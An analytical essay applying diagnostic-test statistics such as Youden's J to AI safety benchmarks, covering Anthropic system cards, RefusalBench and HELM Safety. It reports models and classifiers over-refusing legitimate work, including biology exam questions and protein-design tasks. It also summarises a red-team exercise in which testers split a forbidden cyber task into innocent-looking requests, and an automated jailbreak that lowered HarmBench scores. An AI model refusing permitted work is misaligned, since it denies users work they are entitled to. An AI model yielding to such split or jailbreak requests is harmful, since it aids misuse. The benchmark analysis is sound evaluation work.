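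A study that compares florid cases (patients whose disease is advanced and obvious) with healthy volunteers makes a test look better than it will be in a clinic, because the florid cases raise its sensitivity and the healthy volunteers raise its specificity. Ransohoff and Feinstein wanted researchers to include a broad range of patients on both sides, including people without the disease who have a condition that resembles it. If researchers do this on only one side, the rate measured on the other side stays too high.

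Two later studies measured the size of the effect. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, collected 184 studies of 218 tests. Some studies had recruited known patients and a separate control group, while others had tested people who came to a clinic with a suspected illness. The diagnostic odds ratio was three times as high in the studies with separate control groups (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). For a test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, tripling the odds ratio would raise both to about 0.87, and J from 0.60 to 0.75.

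Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the exercise with 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. In studies that had compared severe cases with healthy controls, the odds ratio was 4.9 times as high. The interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, though its direction is better established. Choosing patients differently can also make a test look worse. In studies that had selected patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, instead of by their symptoms, the odds ratio was about half as high.

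An odds ratio combines the two rates, so neither study shows how much of the inflation came from the florid cases and how much from the healthy controls. For a two-sided safety score, this split matters most.

### Harder prompts for the Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the company reports the new model's test results, contains something close to an experiment on this. It covers four models on a standard set of about 6,000 handwritten prompts. Some clearly violate the company's usage policy, and others are harmless but touch on a sensitive subject. Each test consists of one message and one reply. Anthropic described these tests as saturated, which limited their use for finding changes in behaviour, though they could still reveal a clear decline.

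The design resembles a medical study that compares obvious cases of a disease with healthy people, because it leaves requests that are hard to classify out of both groups. Anthropic's staff reviewed about 700 replies to such requests separately, without scoring them as right or wrong. In one case, a user writing safety training for cleaners asked at what ratios bleach and ammonia become hazardous. Opus 4.5 declined to give ratios and replied that the training did not need them. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is an over-refusal.

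To make the tests harder, Anthropic generated 140,000 new prompts, half of them harmful, and rewrote them in various styles. The rewriting made the purpose of the harmful prompts less explicit and gave the harmless ones elaborate justifications or an academic setting. For example, a question about how unconscious bias forms now came from a psychology student writing a thesis.

Anthropic reported the share of harmful prompts that got a harmless reply and the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. The first is a form of sensitivity, though it also credits a model for answering a harmful prompt safely. The company did not combine the two, but J follows by subtraction:

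| Model | Standard: harmless replies | Standard: over-refusals | Standard: J | Harder: harmless replies | Harder: over-refusals | Harder: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.64% | 0.68% | 0.9896 | 99.18% | 0.04% | 0.9914 |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.69% | 0.83% | 0.9886 | 99.28% | 0.83% | 0.9845 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.70% | 0.26% | 0.9844 | 98.62% | 6.01% | 0.9261 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95% | 0.09% | 0.9786 | 98.40% | 8.50% | 0.8990 |

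The gap between the best and worst J grew from 0.011 on the standard set to 0.092 on the harder set. On the standard set, the effective weight of sensitivity is 1.64 and that of specificity is −0.64, so the models with higher J had fewer misses but somewhat more over-refusals. On the harder set, the weights are 0.09 and 0.91, so the differences in J came mostly from over-refusals.

Sonnet 4.5 came last by J on the standard set because it had the most misses, even though it had the fewest over-refusals. On the harder set it came last because it had by far the most over-refusals. All four models are in the same order by J on both sets, so someone who saw only the scores might miss this change and think that the harder test had confirmed the easier one.

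The two sets differ in more than difficulty. The standard prompts are in seven languages, while the harder ones are only in English. The harder set also has no prompts about high-yield explosives, a subject on which Opus 4.6 was more cautious than on others. Its prompts are machine-written and may have peculiarities that human-written ones would not.

Language does not explain the change. On the English part of the standard set, J ranges only from 0.986 to 0.993, and the effective weight of sensitivity is 1.08. Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of the harmless English prompts there, compared with 8.50% on the harder set. Leaving out explosives could not have produced that increase either. The differences in language and topic may both have helped Opus 4.6, whose over-refusals fell from 0.68% to 0.04%, and Anthropic gave them as the likely reason. Limiting the comparison to English does change one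 detail, since Opus 4.5 then scores higher than Opus 4.6 on the standard prompts but lower on the harder ones.

Anthropic attributed Sonnet 4.5's refusals to the model treating a long justification as a sign of deceit. In the published example, a medical student describes an upcoming presentation at length, then asks which symptoms suggest that an emergency patient has been exposed to a chemical. Sonnet 4.5 declined, and one reason it gave was that the detailed setup seemed designed to establish legitimacy. Opus 4.6 answered the question. Sonnet 4.5 refused 5.32% of the harder harmless prompts when it could reason at length before replying, and 11.69% when it could not.

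The harder set exposed models that distrust elaborate justifications, but a set built around alarming vocabulary or unusual professions might have exposed other models. Opus 4.6's 0.04% is therefore strong evidence that it does not share Sonnet's habit, but weaker evidence about how it handles harmless requests in general.

Rewriting the harmful prompts to make them harder barely changed the scores. On English prompts, Opus 4.6 gave harmless replies to 99.11% of the standard ones and 99.18% of the harder ones, and no other model lost more than 0.4 points. Anthropic concluded that the models still do well when a request is less explicit. But the rewriting may not have hidden much. In the published example, the rewritten prompt leaves out the stated purpose of a plan to recruit vulnerable teenagers for sex work, but it still asks for ways of keeping "communication control" over them, which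 makes the purpose easy to recognise.

With so many prompts, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. Opus 4.5's 0.10-point lead over Opus 4.6 on the harder harmful prompts was statistically significant, but Anthropic's reviewers found no meaningful difference in safety between the two. A larger test can measure small differences near the maximum score more precisely, but only different prompts can reveal weaknesses that the existing ones don't test.

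### A model that refused none of the harmless prompts

Seven months later the other arm was at its limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for single messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran the tests in two ways: through the API, the interface that developers use, with no system prompt, and with the system prompt of the claude.ai website, which contains safety instructions. The values of J again follow from the two published rates:

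| Model | API: harmless replies | API: over-refusals | API: J | claude.ai: harmless replies | claude.ai: over-refusals | claude.ai: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 0.9467 | 99.53% | 0.34% | 0.9919 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 0.9625 | 98.54% | 0.47% | 0.9807 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 0.9608 | 99.20% | 1.54% | 0.9766 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 0.9693 | 99.54% | 0.59% | 0.9895 |

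Through the API, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts, so its J equals its rate of harmless replies to harmful prompts. A later version could improve its score only by handling harmful prompts better. Over-refusals also have almost no influence on the comparison with the other models, where the effective weight of sensitivity is 1.03.

The system prompt made all four models give more harmless replies to harmful prompts and refuse more harmless prompts, and the effective weights became 0.42 for sensitivity and 0.58 for specificity. Fable 5.1 moved from the lowest J to the highest. Both tests used the same models and differed only in the instructions before the user's message.

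The best API figure in the two system cards fell from 99.69% in February to 96.94% in September (or 97.09% for Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards). Anthropic had updated the prompts in the meantime, and it describes its grading in the later tests as deliberately conservative, so the drop does not show that Claude models became worse at handling harmful requests.

Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case the model refused to name a dose for injection but then described how to make injecting safer. Many of these replies discouraged drug use, but the graders counted the procedural detail as a failure. A grader who favours harm reduction might count some of these replies as good answers, which would bring the score on harmful prompts back towards its maximum.

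The pattern continued with the next release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model rarely refused harmless requests, and gave slightly fewer harmless replies than Opus 5, again mainly on illegal drugs. When the company tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, both errors were visible. It helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it also refused malicious requests least often. (A dual-use task is one that could serve either attack or defence.)

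Longer conversations can also lower near-perfect scores on harmful prompts. In the child safety tests in the Fable 5.1 system card, every model gave harmless replies to at least 99.9% of single harmful messages sent through the API. The same models behaved appropriately throughout only 84% to 89% of longer conversations, in which a simulated user pursued a harmful aim over several turns. The single messages were therefore too easy to reveal a weakness that all the models shared, though the margins of error, between 3 and 6 points, are too wide to establish which model is best. Anthropic noted that some failures involved details about grooming that are also available in protective literature, so not every failure was a serious leak.

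### Testing the model or the whole service

Fable 5.1's 0% is for the model alone. Anthropic ran the tests in the table without classifiers, the separate programs that screen users' conversations for dangerous subjects.

The difference was already obvious with Fable 5. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates in the model's system card, and the later figure of 0.01% through the API is consistent with them. But in the June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it had tuned the surrounding safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

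Outside testers found much higher rates on some subjects, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*. The model-testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that the safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in its general index to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks.

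These numbers are compatible with Anthropic's. If 4% of all sessions were about biology and the classifiers blocked every one of them, the overall rate would still be below 5%. A biology teacher would find the product useless, even though a programmer might never notice the safeguards.

A small experiment makes the dependence on subject easy to see. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned and undated online report, describes what happened when its author sent Fable 5 exam questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice tests. There were 15 questions from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of the 120, while Opus 4.8 answered them all. If the classifier also caught every truly harmful request, its J would depend on which of these questions an evaluator chose as the harmless arm:

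| Harmless questions | Blocked | J with a sensitivity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 1.00 |
| All eight subjects | 43 of 120 | 0.64 |
| School biology, college chemistry and college medicine | 32 of 45 | 0.29 |
| School biology only | 15 of 15 | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier blocked 11 of the 15 virology questions, so it seems to have blocked a larger share of school biology questions than of questions on virology, the subject it was presumably built to guard. That difference depends on only four questions and may be due to chance, but the difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be explained that way.

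The results on security are less consistent. The classifier blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, but Vals AI reported almost complete refusal there. The MMLU questions ask for textbook knowledge, and the filter may react mainly to requests involving code or practical operations. If so, even "harmless security questions" is too broad a category to have a meaningful over-refusal rate.

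Scores also depend on how evaluators count blocked requests. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered requests that were blocked for Fable 5. Through the API, the user got a refusal unless the developer had turned on the same fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% with Opus 4.8 filling in and 55.56% with every refusal counted as a failure. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of those tasks triggered the classifiers.

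A developer can also change the service's error rates without retraining the model. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that Anthropic had cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work in virology and toxicology. The outside measurements from the launch period no longer describe the product. Anthropic's own over-refusal figure would not have shown the change, because it measures the model alone.

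In general tests of Fable 5.1 without its classifiers, over-refusals are at 0% and differences in score come from the harmful prompts. In cybersecurity tests, its classifiers flagged every harmful example but also blocked some harmless work. They stopped fewer defensive coding sessions than Fable 5's classifiers did, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. The general and cybersecurity tests cover different subjects, so the comparison isn't controlled. But a score for "Fable 5.1" could mostly measure misses or mostly measure false alarms, depending on whether the evaluator left the classifiers on.

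Anthropic has kept the arrangement in its newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two versions, with strong biology and security safeguards on the version open to everyone.

### Other routes to a ceiling

Easy prompts are one reason for a saturated arm. A filter that blocks a whole topic is another. Such a filter catches every harmful request within the topic, however well the request is disguised, without distinguishing it from the harmless ones. If a share t of a test's harmless prompts fall within the topic, and all the harmful ones do, the filter has

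J = 1 − t.

The score then measures how many harmless prompts the evaluator took from the blocked topic. The filter scores a perfect 1 if they all came from other topics, and 0 if the evaluator paired every harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic.

Real classifiers are rarely this crude, but Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter comes close on difficult tasks. Anthropic reported that the filter triggered consistently across all the tests of hacking ability. Opus 4.8 took over when it did, so the two models' results were nearly identical. For vulnerability research, the filter allows people to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often work. This also blocks some harmless requests, which Anthropic accepts in exchange for a wider safety margin.

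Even a topic filter can miss requests that do not appear to belong to the topic. Anthropic hired a company called Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. In about 74 hours, the company's testers could not get a working attack from the model alone. In ten attempts, they split a forbidden task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these attempts produced a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expected that weaker models could have done about as well unaided, so the practical danger may have been small. Still, the perfect result on fixed examples does not cover tasks split up this way.

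Coarse grading can also push one side of the score to its limit. A grader who has to choose between "refused" and "answered" must put partial help, such as Gemini's hedged replies in *RefusalBench*, in one of the two categories. If the grader goes by the opening refusal, a reply that declines to name a dose and then explains the injection counts as a correct refusal. The same reply would be a miss under the stricter rule in Anthropic's new tests on covert influence campaigns, which count partial help towards a harmful outcome as harmful even if the model never completes the request.

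Anthropic grades replies to harmless prompts less strictly than replies to harmful ones. It counts a reply as an over-refusal only if the model "declined to engage", so a vague or heavily hedged reply might well pass. Grading one arm strictly and the other leniently would tend to produce the pattern in the Fable 5.1 table, which shows misses but no over-refusals. It is impossible to tell from the published rates how much of this pattern comes from the grading. Finding out would require grading the replies to harmless prompts for how much help they gave.

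Developers also use the tests to guide training. While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing unusually many harmless prompts, traced the problem to prompts that contained images, and corrected it later in training. This is a sensible use of a test, and it probably improved the model for people who send it images. But after several generations of such corrections, a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the test does not detect.

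With public tests there is the further risk that a model has seen the prompts themselves during training. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, describe this risk along with saturation, and point to one existing collection of safety tests on which models average at least 99%. Their remedy is to generate new prompts for each round of testing. They favour prompts on which models disagree. If a share p of the models handle a prompt correctly, they rate its ability to separate models as

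p(1 − p),

which is largest when half the models succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. A saturated arm is one made up almost entirely of prompts with a value near zero.

Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the smallest handled 93.8% of the new harmful prompts safely and the largest 85.5%. On the older tests, the gap between them was 1.1 points. Across 24 models, the ranking on the new prompts was unrelated to the ranking on the nine older safety tests combined (rank correlation −0.016), mainly because two of the older tests measured offensive language in the models' output. When only the seven refusal tests were counted, the correlation rose to 0.67, so tests with scores near the ceiling still provided a good deal of information about how the models ranked.

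The wider gap among the Gemma models does not show that any of them had memorised the older prompts. Deniz and colleagues selected their prompts for difficulty and for disagreement between models, and both criteria would widen the gap even if no model had seen an older test. To detect memorisation, an evaluator would need new prompts that are no harder than the old ones.

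## Two published benchmarks in which the score became one-sided

*RefusalBench* and HELM Safety each combine tests of harmful and harmless requests into one score, and both scores have come to depend mostly on one kind of error. Among the strictest models in *RefusalBench*, scores differ almost entirely because of over-refusals. In HELM Safety, an average of five tests run by researchers at Stanford University, scores differ because of how models respond to harmful requests, and over-refusals hardly affect them.

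### The design of *RefusalBench*

Weidener and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 47 research tasks in protein design. The versions ask for the same kind of work in similar terms but concern different proteins. The harmless version uses an ordinary human protein. The borderline and dual-use versions use proteins that official lists connect with dangerous organisms or toxins, and the dual-use prompts draw on the most restrictive lists. A fixed rule based on these lists assigned the labels, so nobody had to decide prompt by prompt what counts as dangerous.

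The matching is a strength. If the dangerous prompts were longer than the harmless ones, or contained technical terms that the harmless ones lacked, a model could tell them apart without recognising any danger. Weidener and colleagues checked for both problems and found neither.

In May 2026, 19 models each received the 141 prompts five times, giving about 235 replies per model for each of the three groups. Three AI judges sorted every reply into one of five categories, and no judge graded a model from its own company. The published refusal rates count both direct refusals and indirect ones, in which the model deflects the request or answers a changed version of it.

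Their main J compares the dual-use prompts with the harmless ones. The borderline prompts, a third of the benchmark, don't enter into it.

### Four Claude models with no misses

Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt in every trial, so each model's J equals the share of harmless prompts it answered.

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, with J values of 0.671 and 0.667. Opus 4.7 then refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered in most trials, and no prompt changed in the other direction. Of the 23, 21 were harmless and two were borderline. These extra refusals lowered J to 0.234. Chance is unlikely to produce such a one-sided change, so there is strong evidence that Opus 4.7 refused more legitimate work of this kind.

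Weidener and colleagues go further and call the change "not a safety improvement", but their dual-use prompts can't settle that. As they point out, Opus 4.5 already refused all of these prompts, so a later version could do as well or worse, but not better. Answering 5% of them would have lowered Opus 4.7's J from 0.234 to 0.184. The stricter version may also stop some disguised requests that Opus 4.5 would have answered, but *RefusalBench* contains no attempts to trick a model, so J would be 0.234 whether or not it does.

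Weidener and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.8 to their public leaderboard. It refused 57% of the harmless prompts and, again, 100% of the dual-use ones, for a J of 0.43. They had replaced two of the three judges by then, so the comparison with Opus 4.7 is not exact. If the comparison holds, J nearly doubled between the two versions, entirely because of fewer over-refusals.

The results for these models probably reflect a filter in front of the model as much as the model itself. The judges attributed 99.8% of the Claude refusals to a safety policy, which suggests a few standard responses rather than a new decision each time. In a smaller experiment on 12 of the 47 tasks, Weidener and colleagues varied the system prompt. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use prompt regardless of the system prompt, and only their refusals of harmless prompts changed. Sonnet 4.6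 refused 41.7% of the harmless prompts without a system prompt and 61.7% when the system prompt described the user as a credentialed researcher, so its J on these tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.38. For Opus 4.7, the refusal rate rose from 83.3% to 100%, and J fell from 0.17 to 0. It is odd that this description of the user led to more refusals, but 12 harmless prompts are too few to support a strong conclusion.

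J also depends heavily on which harmless tasks the benchmark includes. Taken together, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of the harmless prompts about predicting a protein's structure, 83.6% of those about designing enzymes, and all of those about making a protein more stable. For these models, a benchmark with only one of these kinds of task would give a J of 0.90, 0.16 or 0, respectively, though the last figure rests on only three prompts. The dual-use refusal rate would be 100% in each case.

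### Two versions of J

Besides the 141 main prompts, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 that any well-behaved model should refuse. Each is a request for practical help in making something more harmful, with no stated defensive or medical purpose. The **dual-use J** is the refusal rate on the dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate on the harmless prompts. Weidener and colleagues also calculated a **plain-harm J**, which subtracts the same harmless-prompt rate from the refusal rate on the 15 plainly harmful prompts.

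| Model | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | Plainly harmful refused | Dual-use J | Plain-harm J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
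| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% | 0.064 | 0.889 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 9.3% | 0.013 | 0.093 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks eighth of 19 by the dual-use J and second by the plain-harm J. It refused nearly all the openly dangerous prompts and few others. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super shows the same pattern. Each Claude model has the same J in both columns because it refused every prompt in both harmful sets. Opus 4.5 still drops from third to sixth because other models overtake it.

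The paper uses the dual-use J for its main results, but on the public leaderboard Weidener and colleagues sort the models by the plain-harm J and label it "the paper's headline metric". A reader who trusts the label would wrongly conclude that Gemini is one of the best-calibrated models in the paper's main analysis, where its dual-use J is 0.132.

The plain-harm J can give nearly the same score to a model that is too cautious and one that isn't cautious enough. Kimi K2.6 refuses all the plainly harmful prompts and 91.5% of the harmless ones, for a score of 0.085. Amazon Nova Pro refuses none of the harmless prompts but answers more than 90% of the plainly harmful ones, for a score of 0.093. With one fewer refusal among its 75 replies to the plainly harmful prompts, Nova would have scored below Kimi. A laboratory would find Kimi almost useless for ordinary work and would get almost no protection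 against misuse from Nova.

GPT-5.4 Mini's results are puzzling because it refused a larger share of the dual-use prompts than of the plainly harmful ones. The grading may partly explain this. For the 15 plainly harmful prompts, Weidener and colleagues replaced the AI judges with a program that searches the start of each reply for typical refusal phrases. When they compared the two methods on 150 other prompts, the methods disagreed on four, and each time the program had missed a hedged refusal. About 15% of GPT-5.4 Mini's replies to dual-use prompts were indirect refusals, which such a program could easily miss. But the model also refused 27.2% of the dual-use prompts directly, so the grading is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

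The plainly harmful set has only 15 prompts, so a perfect refusal rate on it is also weak evidence that a model rarely fails to refuse such requests.

### Strict models and permissive models

Over all 19 models, neither error rate is close to saturated. Refusals of dual-use prompts range from 0% to 100%, and refusals of harmless prompts from 0% to 91.5%. But the models fall into two groups. Seven (the four Claude models, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20) refuse more than 80% of the dual-use prompts, and the other twelve refuse less than 43%. Because of this split, the overall ranges aren't enough to show that J measures both errors.

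The published rates give these effective weights, the shares of the variation in the dual-use J that come from each arm:

| Models | Dual-use refused | Harmless refused | Effective weight of sensitivity | Effective weight of specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0–100% | 0–91.5% | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| Seven strict models | 81.7–100% | 3.0–91.5% | −0.03 | 1.03 |
| Twelve permissive models | 0–42.1% | 0–6.0% | 1.12 | −0.12 |

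Among the strict models, J measures over-refusal. Grok 4.20 has the highest score of the seven even though it misses the most dual-use prompts, because it refuses only 3% of the harmless ones. Among the permissive models, all of which answer at least 94% of the harmless prompts, J measures misses. The calculation for the whole panel misleads anyone choosing between strict models, because it suggests that a higher J mainly reflects fewer misses rather than fewer over-refusals.

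Splitting the models by how often they refuse dual-use prompts necessarily narrows the range of refusal rates within each group, so some of the shift in weights comes from the split. But there is a natural place to split them, since no model refuses between 42.1% and 81.7% of these prompts. The split also matches the choice facing a company that has decided it needs a strict model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is among the permissive models on the dual-use prompts and among the strict ones on the plainly harmful prompts. Eight models, including Gemini, refused at least 96% of the plainly harmful set. Their J values on that set range from 0.085 to 0.970, and the effective weight of specificity among them is 1.02. Choosing easier harmful prompts therefore changes which models count as strict, but J still measures over-refusal among the strict models.

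### Whether refusing a dual-use prompt is correct

All of this assumes that refusing a dual-use prompt is right, which is open to doubt. The dual-use prompts differ from the 15 plainly harmful ones mainly in keeping a legitimate research context. People who develop drugs against a dangerous organism have to work on its proteins, and Weidener and colleagues list such projects among those a refusal would block. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't confirm whether strict models refuse dual-use prompts correctly or out of excessive caution, which experts would have to judge for each prompt.

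If experts judged half of the dual-use prompts acceptable to answer, a model that refused only the other half and answered every harmless prompt would make no mistakes. Its dual-use J would be 0.5, well below the 0.671 of Claude Opus 4.5, which refuses a third of the harmless prompts. Gemini's 0.132 might then reflect a reasonable policy of helping with research on dangerous proteins unless the user wants to do harm, or it might reflect carelessness. Gemini gave partial help on most of the dual-use prompts, and the refusal rates don't measure whether that help would be useful to an attacker.

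Weidener and colleagues prefer the dual-use J because telling apart requests with the same wording is harder and, in their view, more relevant to biosecurity. The plain-harm J avoids the doubt about the labels, but its prompts are no longer matched in wording, since the harmful ones state aims that never occur in the harmless ones. The dual-use J measures how strongly a model reacts to a protein's official classification, so it reflects the ability to recognise harmful requests only as far as that classification matches which requests are harmful.

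The objection does not change the conclusion about the Claude models. Their scores are the same in both versions. All the differences between them arise in the harmless arm, which contains the prompts whose labels are least in dispute. If some of their refusals of dual-use prompts were also mistakes, the models over-refuse even more than J indicates.

### HELM Safety and the weight of over-refusal

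Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) created *HELM Safety* to make safety results comparable between companies, which mostly reported different tests or none. They ran five existing tests on 24 models and published all the results. HarmBench contains harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and harassment. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests that any model should refuse, and AnthropicRedTeam contains people's attempts to provoke a model into harmful replies. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions to test for social stereotypes. The fifth test, *XSTest*, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones.

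Two AI models grade each reply in every test except BBQ. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and the overall score is their plain average.

In HELM Safety, only the safe prompts in *XSTest* measure over-refusal. *XSTest* makes up a fifth of the overall score, and five ninths of its prompts are safe, so over-refusal has a nominal weight of one ninth. A model that refused 38% of the safe prompts, as Llama 2 did when Röttger and colleagues tested it, would lose only about 0.04 points overall. It would lose the same amount if its HarmBench score fell from 0.98 to 0.77.

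The low weight becomes a problem for a model that refuses too much. Imagine one that refuses every request in the four tests with open-ended replies but answers the BBQ questions normally, with a score of 0.96. If the judges give full marks for refusing an unsafe prompt and none for refusing a safe one, it gets 1 on three of the tests and 0.44 on *XSTest*. Its overall score is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.44 + 0.96)/5 = 0.88.

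On a refusal test scored by J it would get 0. Here it would beat two of the six real models in a table that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compiled from the HELM Safety leaderboard in November 2025:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | *XSTest* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
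| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The HarmBench scores spread from 0.40 to 0.98, while no model scored below 0.92 on any other test. One way to measure how much each test matters is to calculate the variance of its six scores and divide by the sum of the five variances. Another is its effective weight in the average, which also takes account of how the tests vary together:

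| Test | Written weight | Share of summed variances | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 20% | 96.8% | 82% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20% | 1.6% | 9% |
| BBQ | 20% | 0.9% | 5% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 20% | 0.5% | 4% |
| *XSTest* | 20% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

HarmBench's effective weight is the lower of its two figures because models that do well on it also tend to do slightly better on SimpleSafetyTests, BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam, and the calculation assigns part of the shared variation to those tests. XSTest contributes almost nothing by either measure.

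Ranking the six models by HarmBench alone would give nearly the same order as ranking them by the average of all five tests. The only difference is that Gemini 2.5 Pro trails Llama 4 Maverick by 0.01 on HarmBench but is ahead of it on the average.

Even the small differences on *XSTest* are hard to interpret, because the table gives only a single score that combines the two errors. DeepSeek R1's 0.95 means it lost the equivalent of about 22 of the 450 prompts. If all the losses were on safe prompts, it refused about 9% of those prompts. If they were all on unsafe prompts, it helped with about 11% of those and never over-refused.

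The gaps on HarmBench still matter. A model that scores 0.40 probably helps with far more harmful requests than one that scores 0.98, and a buyer should know that. But the average adds little to what HarmBench already shows, and it makes the gaps look smaller, as with Grok-4 and GPT-5, which are 0.58 apart on HarmBench but 0.14 apart overall.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) used the HELM Safety benchmark as one of 37 indicators for grading nine AI companies. Seven experts assigned the grades after considering all the evidence, so a single score can't have affected them much. The institute described the HELM indicator as covering robustness, fairness and resistance to harmful behaviour. This accurately describes what varies in the score, except that fairness accounts for only about 5% of the variation among the six models of 2025.

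### What HarmBench measures

In November 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues wrote that the top models' high scores suggested saturation and called for harder tests. They had tried one themselves, using HarmBench requests with text added by an automated attack that can get a model to drop its safeguards. The scores of nine models fell by about a quarter on average. The four best models on the ordinary requests had been within 0.13 of each other. Under attack, the gap between the best and worst of those four was 0.28, and GPT-4o mini moved from fourth place to second.

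According to the *HarmBench* page in Stanford AIMS's database of AI tests, the original HarmBench applied 16 methods of attack, while the HELM Safety leaderboard puts each request to the model directly, without an attack. Even in this easier form, HarmBench distinguishes between the models in HELM Safety.

The saturation extends beyond the six models in the institute's table. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the results of 81 models on the version of HELM Safety current in June 2026, to test whether the benchmark measures a single trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. A reply passed only if both AI judges gave it a perfect mark. Even so, the average pass rates on SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the unsafe prompts of XSTest were between 0.92 and 0.94, and nearly every model passed nearly every prompt. On HarmBench the average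 was 0.67. The three saturated tests do little to separate the models on the leaderboard, though Stewart and colleagues note that these tests might still separate weaker models.

The audit left out the safe prompts in Röttger and colleagues' *XSTest*, so it provides no evidence about over-refusal. Stanford AIMS marks all of *XSTest* as saturated, including the safe prompts. But it also marks HarmBench as saturated, which is hard to reconcile with a pass rate of 0.67. The narrow range of *XSTest* scores in the Stanford AIMS table is better evidence that the safe prompts no longer separate leading models, though it comes from only six of them.

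Since HarmBench was the only one of the four tests with enough variation left to analyse, Stewart and colleagues examined it prompt by prompt. They used item response theory, a method that designers of school exams use to study individual questions. In a common version, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the prompt, a is how sharply the prompt separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If HarmBench measures one trait, a single θ for each model should be enough to predict which prompts it passes. If it measures several, each model needs several values.

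To compare the two possibilities, the researchers repeatedly hid a fifth of the replies, fitted the formulas to the rest and tried to predict the hidden ones. They measured the errors by log-loss, for which lower is better. The best formula with one trait had a log-loss of 0.322. Another formula had three traits, one for each type of HarmBench prompt: direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Its log-loss was 0.258, and it predicted better in all five rounds.

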